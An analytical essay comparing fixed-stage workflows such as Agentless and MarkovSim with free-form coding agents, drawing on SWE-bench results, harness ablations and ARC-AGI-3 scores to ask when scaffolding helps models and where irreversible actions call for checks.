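*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to try to repair bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public Python projects. It took every bug through the same stages in the same order. A repair counts if it passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

1. **Locate.** The model reads the names of the project's files and lists the suspicious ones, and a search of their contents adds others. The model then narrows three files down to particular functions and lines. It does the last part of this four times per bug.
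2. **Repair.** For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten possible repairs, or 40 in all.
3. **Validate.** The model writes a test that reproduces the bug. Software runs this test and the project's existing ones, discards the repairs that do worse, and submits the most common of those that remain.

Agentless fixed 96 of 300 bugs (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, a free-form agent that could search, edit and run code in any order, used the same model and fixed 18.3% at an average cost of $2.53. Xia and colleagues argue that because free-form agents could take 30 or 40 turns on a bug, an early mistake could affect every later decision.

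The sequence works because almost every repair involves finding the fault, changing the code and testing the change, wherever the fault is. But some free-form agents did better than SWE-agent. With GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover-v2 fixed only four fewer bugs than Agentless, and Moatless fixed 24.7% at a fifth of Agentless's price.

Agentless also can't return to an earlier stage. When the model worked from file names alone, its shortlist missed the right file for 21% of the bugs. Searching file contents could recover some of these, but if both methods missed the file, Agentless couldn't search again later. A free-form agent that finds nothing wrong in one file can open another.

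### The same bugs with free-form agents

In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for errors. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with Agentless, the best open-source system at the time. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* later reported results for one model with both a staged workflow and a free-form agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard then tracked newer models, mostly with mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple ReAct loop and which has a command line as its only tool.

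| Model | Design | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| o1 | Agentless | 48% |
| o3-mini | Agentless | 39% |
| o3-mini | Free-form, with editing tools | 61% |
| GPT-5 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

The two o3-mini results come closest to isolating the effect of the design, and the free-form version fixed 22 percentage points more of the bugs. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used slightly different versions of the model. OpenAI also averaged the results of up to five repairs per bug, whereas the original Agentless used tests to pick one of 40. The full Agentless method might have narrowed the gap.

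With mini-SWE-agent unchanged, the score rose by 28 points between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, which shows the effect of better models. However, the bugs are public, so newer models may have seen some of the repairs in training. Better models also improved results with fixed stages, as o1 scored about 15 points more than GPT-4o with Agentless. The leaderboard has no fixed-stage entries, so it doesn't show how Agentless would perform with a 2026 model.

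Vals AI also ran some models in more elaborate free-form agents. GPT-5.5 fixed 76.4% of the bugs when run in OpenAI's Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Codex and Claude Code cost half as much per bug as mini-SWE-agent, or less. All three agents let the model choose the steps, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of fixed stages.

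The minimal design has limits on longer tasks. In *AutoLab* (2026), models had to repeatedly speed up a working program, and with mini-SWE-agent they tended to submit too early. The researchers had to add instructions for the models to persist.

Fixed stages can also serve as training for a free-form agent. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model that first learned Agentless's steps and then trained on recorded runs of SWE-agent. As a free-form agent, it fixed 48.6% of the bugs on a single attempt. Given ten attempts per bug, it fixed 74.0% at least once. With Agentless, the model needed 30 attempts per bug to reach 73.8%, but that version had not been trained on the SWE-agent runs.

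### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, changed one part of a coding agent at a time and kept the model the same. The first part was a written plan that the model kept and updated. The second was a set of special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Without them, the model had to use the command line. The third was software that shortened the history before it outgrew the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed without and then with each part, for three of the four models.

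| Addition | Nemotron 3 30B | Nemotron 3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | 13.6% → 25.2% | 67.8% → 65.8% | 69.0% → 68.6% |
| Special tools | 10.2% → 25.2% | 69.4% → 65.8% | 45.4% → 68.6% |
| Shortened history, 32,000-token window | 9.4% → 21.2% | 6.4% → 55.6% | 12.6% → 63.8% |
| Shortened history, 128,000-token window | 24.8% → 25.2% | 59.8% → 65.8% | 67.4% → 68.6% |

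The plan helped only the weakest of these models make more repairs. The share of that model's runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% without the plan to 28% with it. For the two stronger models, the plan barely changed the number of repairs but cut the cost by about 30%, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit. The model writes the plan and can depart from it, so the plan isn't a gate.

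The results for tools are less consistent. The largest Nemotron model did better with only the command line, while Mistral lost 23 points. But the same Mistral model fixed 66.4% of the bugs in Vals AI's test with mini-SWE-agent, which also offers only a command line. So the loss probably comes from how Fan and colleagues built their command-line version rather than from a general need for special tools.

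Unlike planning, shortening the history helped the stronger models most. With the small window, it added 49 points for the largest Nemotron model and 12 for the smallest. A strong model can make use of a long run only if the software keeps the history from overflowing. In this test, better models therefore needed less scaffolding for planning but not for memory.

### MarkovSim and the use of stages to limit memory

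*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a state machine to manage memory in engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded beam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first agrees on a problem statement and a plan with an engineer. It then builds the simulation step by step, writing the commands for each step, testing them on a temporary copy and revising them if a check fails. The model names the next state, and code accepts it only if the transition is permitted.

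Each time the model starts writing, checking or revising, the software clears the conversation and gives the model a new summary with the current step, the plan for it and a list of what the simulation already contains. The earlier work stays on disk, where the model can look it up. In one run with 789 model calls, the context restarted at about 11,000 tokens each time and never exceeded 47,000. Across all 18 runs, it stayed below 55,000.

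Sixteen of the runs produced an answer within 10% of the published value. But Lei and colleagues did not compare MarkovSim with a free-form agent or with a version that kept its whole history, and they write that its properties were "demonstrated rather than compared". The results show that an agent can work this way for hundreds of calls, but they do not show whether the state machine made it more accurate. MarkovSim also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which filled the engineer's role and requested corrections at 27 of 134 reviews.

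Like Agentless's stages, MarkovSim's states suit almost any problem of the same kind. When the model is given a problem, it writes a plan containing the steps specific to that problem. Neither system needs a developer to foresee every step.

Other researchers have made the comparison that MarkovSim lacks, although their systems track progress in different ways. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Code, using the same model, did better on long computer tasks with an added layer that records the state of the task. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent normally saw its last three screenshots. Its score on 93 tasks fell by 6.6 percentage points when it saw only the latest one and by 5.5 when it saw all of them, though each version ran only once. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 twelve hours per task. Restarting them regularly with a file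 of notes on their progress often worked better than one continuous session.

### What changed between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with people. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The setup alone made a difference of about 30 points, which could look like evidence for more structure.

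*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize wrote about an earlier model, explains the adaptation. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the test fell from about $26,000 to $19,000.

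OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Before the changes, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and eventually it could no longer see its oldest moves.

The gap shows that even a very strong model can depend on the surrounding software for its memory. It is not evidence for or against gates, because neither setup divides a game into stages or limits which moves the model may make.

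### When a wrong attempt can't be undone

Memory matters less in most customer conversations because they are short. The insurance conversations in Dennis and colleagues' test needed only about 7,000 tokens per call, fewer than MarkovSim starts with after a reset. The lesson applies more when a patient returns over several months or an agent has to read long records.

The ability to search without a planned path should transfer better, for example to a billing error that nobody has seen before. An agent limited to one stage's tools could get stuck on it, just as Agentless can't go back for a file it missed.

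Repeated attempts raised Kimi-Dev's score from 48.6% to 74.0%, but they are much harder to use in customer or patient conversations, because a customer has only one conversation and a patient can't be given ten different doses to find the one that works. A company can still draft several replies before sending one, or calculate a refund on a copy of the account, as MarkovSim does with its simulations.

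Choosing among drafts also requires a reliable test. Even in software, the model in Agentless wrote tests that reproduced the bug for 213 of 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed when the correct repair was applied. In a conversation about chest pain, there is usually no way to test the advice before the patient acts on it.

MarkovSim's two failures show why correcting errors later isn't enough. In the first, two steps used different units. The agent noticed only when it extracted the results, and its attempted repair damaged the simulation so badly that the run ended without an answer. In the second, the final stress value had the wrong sign, and neither the automatic checks nor the reviewing model caught it. An engineer can restart from an earlier file, but a pharmacy can't undo an error once a patient has taken the wrong medicine.

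Like τ-bench, SWE-bench doesn't score the order of steps, so a 97% score on software repair is weak evidence that the same model would verify a caller before discussing her account.

Robots face a similar problem with actions that can't be undone. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot whose model chooses each next action in a free loop but may take only one action per turn because the consequences are hard to predict. The model also can't decide whether an evaluation takes place. A pharmacy could similarly let a model choose the sequence of steps for investigating a patient's request, while software requires a check before each medicine order.
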